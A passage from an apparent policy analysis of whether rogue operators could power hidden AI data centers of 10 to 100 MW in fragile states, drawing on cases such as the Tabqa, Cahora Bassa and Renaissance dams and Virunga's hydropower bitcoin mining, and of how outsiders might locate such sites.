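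The clearest counterexample is Syria's Tabqa dam on the Euphrates, which the Islamic State held from 2014 to 2017. The dam kept producing electricity, though well below its capacity of about 800 MW. The group kept the existing engineers, some of whom the Syrian government reportedly continued to pay. Fighting badly damaged the power station when the group lost the dam. Until then, an armed group under attack by several great powers controlled enough electricity for a 10 MW site, and probably a 100 MW one. It would have had much more trouble importing the chips.

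### Is one good site enough?

A rogue operator needs only one building with a good power supply, which is a strong objection to comparing countries by national totals. The objection largely holds for a 10 MW site. Nigeria's grid collapses don't affect a site with its own gas engines, and a small hydropower station can serve a data center even if the nearest town has no electricity.

Eastern Congo shows that this can work in a very badly governed area. Virunga National Park has built several small hydropower stations in a region with dozens of armed groups, and since 2020 it has mined bitcoin with surplus power from one of them, which has a capacity of roughly 15 MW. The Kibali gold mine, farther north, has about three times that much hydropower capacity. Both have foreign backers and rely on private armed guards for protection instead of the weak state.

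War can increase the power available at a good site. In the 1980s, rebels in Mozambique destroyed the lines that carried power from the Cahora Bassa dam to South Africa. The power station survived, but exports did not properly resume until the late 1990s, so its capacity of about 2,000 MW had almost no customers for more than a decade. A data center beside the dam would have had far more power than it could use, if its owners could have brought equipment and staff through a war zone.

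A country's total power supply matters more when a site needs 100 MW. The Renaissance Dam can produce 5,150 MW, but its expected output averages about 1,800 MW over a year. A 100 MW site would use nearly 6 percent of that average, and a 1 GW site more than half. When water is short, the utility has to take that power from other customers, even if the data center is next to the dam. Similarly, when gas is short, a data center that shares a gas field with a city takes fuel from the city. In a country short of power, a site with a good supply has many rivals for it, including armed groups.

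Governments also want to use good sites. Laos plans to develop industrial zones near power stations to attract heavy electricity users and reduce losses on long lines, according to Smart City Korea's *Laos' New Energy Strategy and Opportunities for Korean Companies* (2025). A 100 MW data center would be easier to build in such a zone, but officials would have planned the land and would know who the tenants were.

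Large sites are also easier to search for because few places can power them. Ethiopia has fewer than 20 large hydropower stations, and their locations are public. Outsiders looking for a 100 MW site could start with the land around those dams, the main substations and the biggest bitcoin mines. A 10 MW site could be beside any of hundreds of small dams, mines, factories and gas flares across the six countries, or it could run on diesel where there is no power station.
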